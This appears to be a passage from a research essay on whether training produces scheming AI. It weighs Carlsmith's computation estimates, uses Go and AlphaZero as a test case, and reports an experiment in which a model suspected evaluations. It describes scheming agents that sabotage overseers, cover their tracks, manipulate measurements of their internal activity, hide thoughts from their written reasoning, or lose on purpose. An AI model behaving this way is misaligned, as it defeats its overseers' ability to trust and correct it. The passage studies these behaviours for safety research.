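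One objection is that training rewards only results that come within a limited time. If an episode lasts an hour, the reward can't directly reinforce a plan that takes a year to gain power. So scheming is possible but not certain. But a capable planner may plan much further ahead than its training episodes lasted, as people do when they work toward a career they have never experienced.

The argument also seems to assume that overseers must catch every violation. They may only need to catch enough that the agent can't systematically benefit from the rest, though even that is hard. If imperfect detection is the problem, it also affects rewards based on the agent's internal activity, because the agent might learn to manipulate the measurements of that activity.

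In Go, the part of the argument about detection does not apply. AlphaZero set the probability of illegal moves to zero, so it never broke a rule and could not learn to break one unnoticed. The part about resources still applies to a program whose goal is to win, but only if it knows that computers exist and that it could acquire them.

Carlsmith points out that scheming takes extra computation, which is a reason to expect training to work against it, at least a little. A schemer may also spend effort sabotaging its overseers and covering its tracks, although it could choose not to. A system that simply wants what training rewards can put that effort into the task.

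Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for a network that can perform fewer than 10,000 steps of computation in sequence. If deciding to play along takes at least ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. A schemer might need fewer parameters to store its goal, because it can have almost any long-term goal, including a simpler one. Carlsmith guesses that this would save at most about 0.0001% of a very large network's parameters, so he expects the extra computation to outweigh the saving.

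AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, and 0.1% of that is less than two. Losing two simulations would very rarely change the result of a game. Carlsmith calls the estimate hazy and says that other influences, such as when training stops, could outweigh such differences. A network might also reason about scheming in parallel, or store its decision to play along instead of working it out again each time.

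Carlsmith also considers whether a system does better at a task when it cares about the task itself. He imagines two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other because he'll eventually receive money to spend on something else he loves. Carlsmith would bet on the first man to stack better, but he doesn't put much weight on the comparison for AI.

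Even a small disadvantage from scheming matters more in a closed game than elsewhere. When a judge checks only some of an agent's work, reasoning about the judge can earn enough extra reward to make up for the disadvantage. In Go, it earns nothing, so nothing offsets the disadvantage. This explains why training would favor a player that just wants to win, which the no-gain argument did not. But the effect may be too weak to matter in a real training run. In Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' experiment, reasoning about the monitor became more common even though it earned no extra reward.

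Training a language model on Go could test this more directly, because the environment would stay closed but the player would already know about training. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' results suggest how readily such a player might suspect a test. Before they gave Kimi K2.6 any traits, it raised the possibility of a test in 25% of monitored sales episodes and 16% of monitored typecheck episodes. When they asked it directly, it classified almost every episode as an evaluation. However, the question itself may have suggested the answer, and a Go board would give the model far fewer clues than those tasks, which contained policy documents and monitoring files.

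Researchers could make the result of each game the only reward and track whether the model's written reasoning mentions graders or retraining more or less often as it improves. If the mentions become rarer, training might be removing thoughts that don't increase the reward, or the model might still have those thoughts but no longer write them down.

Researchers could also test a model by announcing a change in the scoring, though an Atari agent would not understand the announcement. If they said that losses would now earn +1, a model that wanted the reward would start losing on purpose, and so would a schemer that expected training to continue. To tell the two apart, the researchers could say that training had ended. The schemer might then stop trying to score well, but only if it believed them and saw something to gain by stopping.
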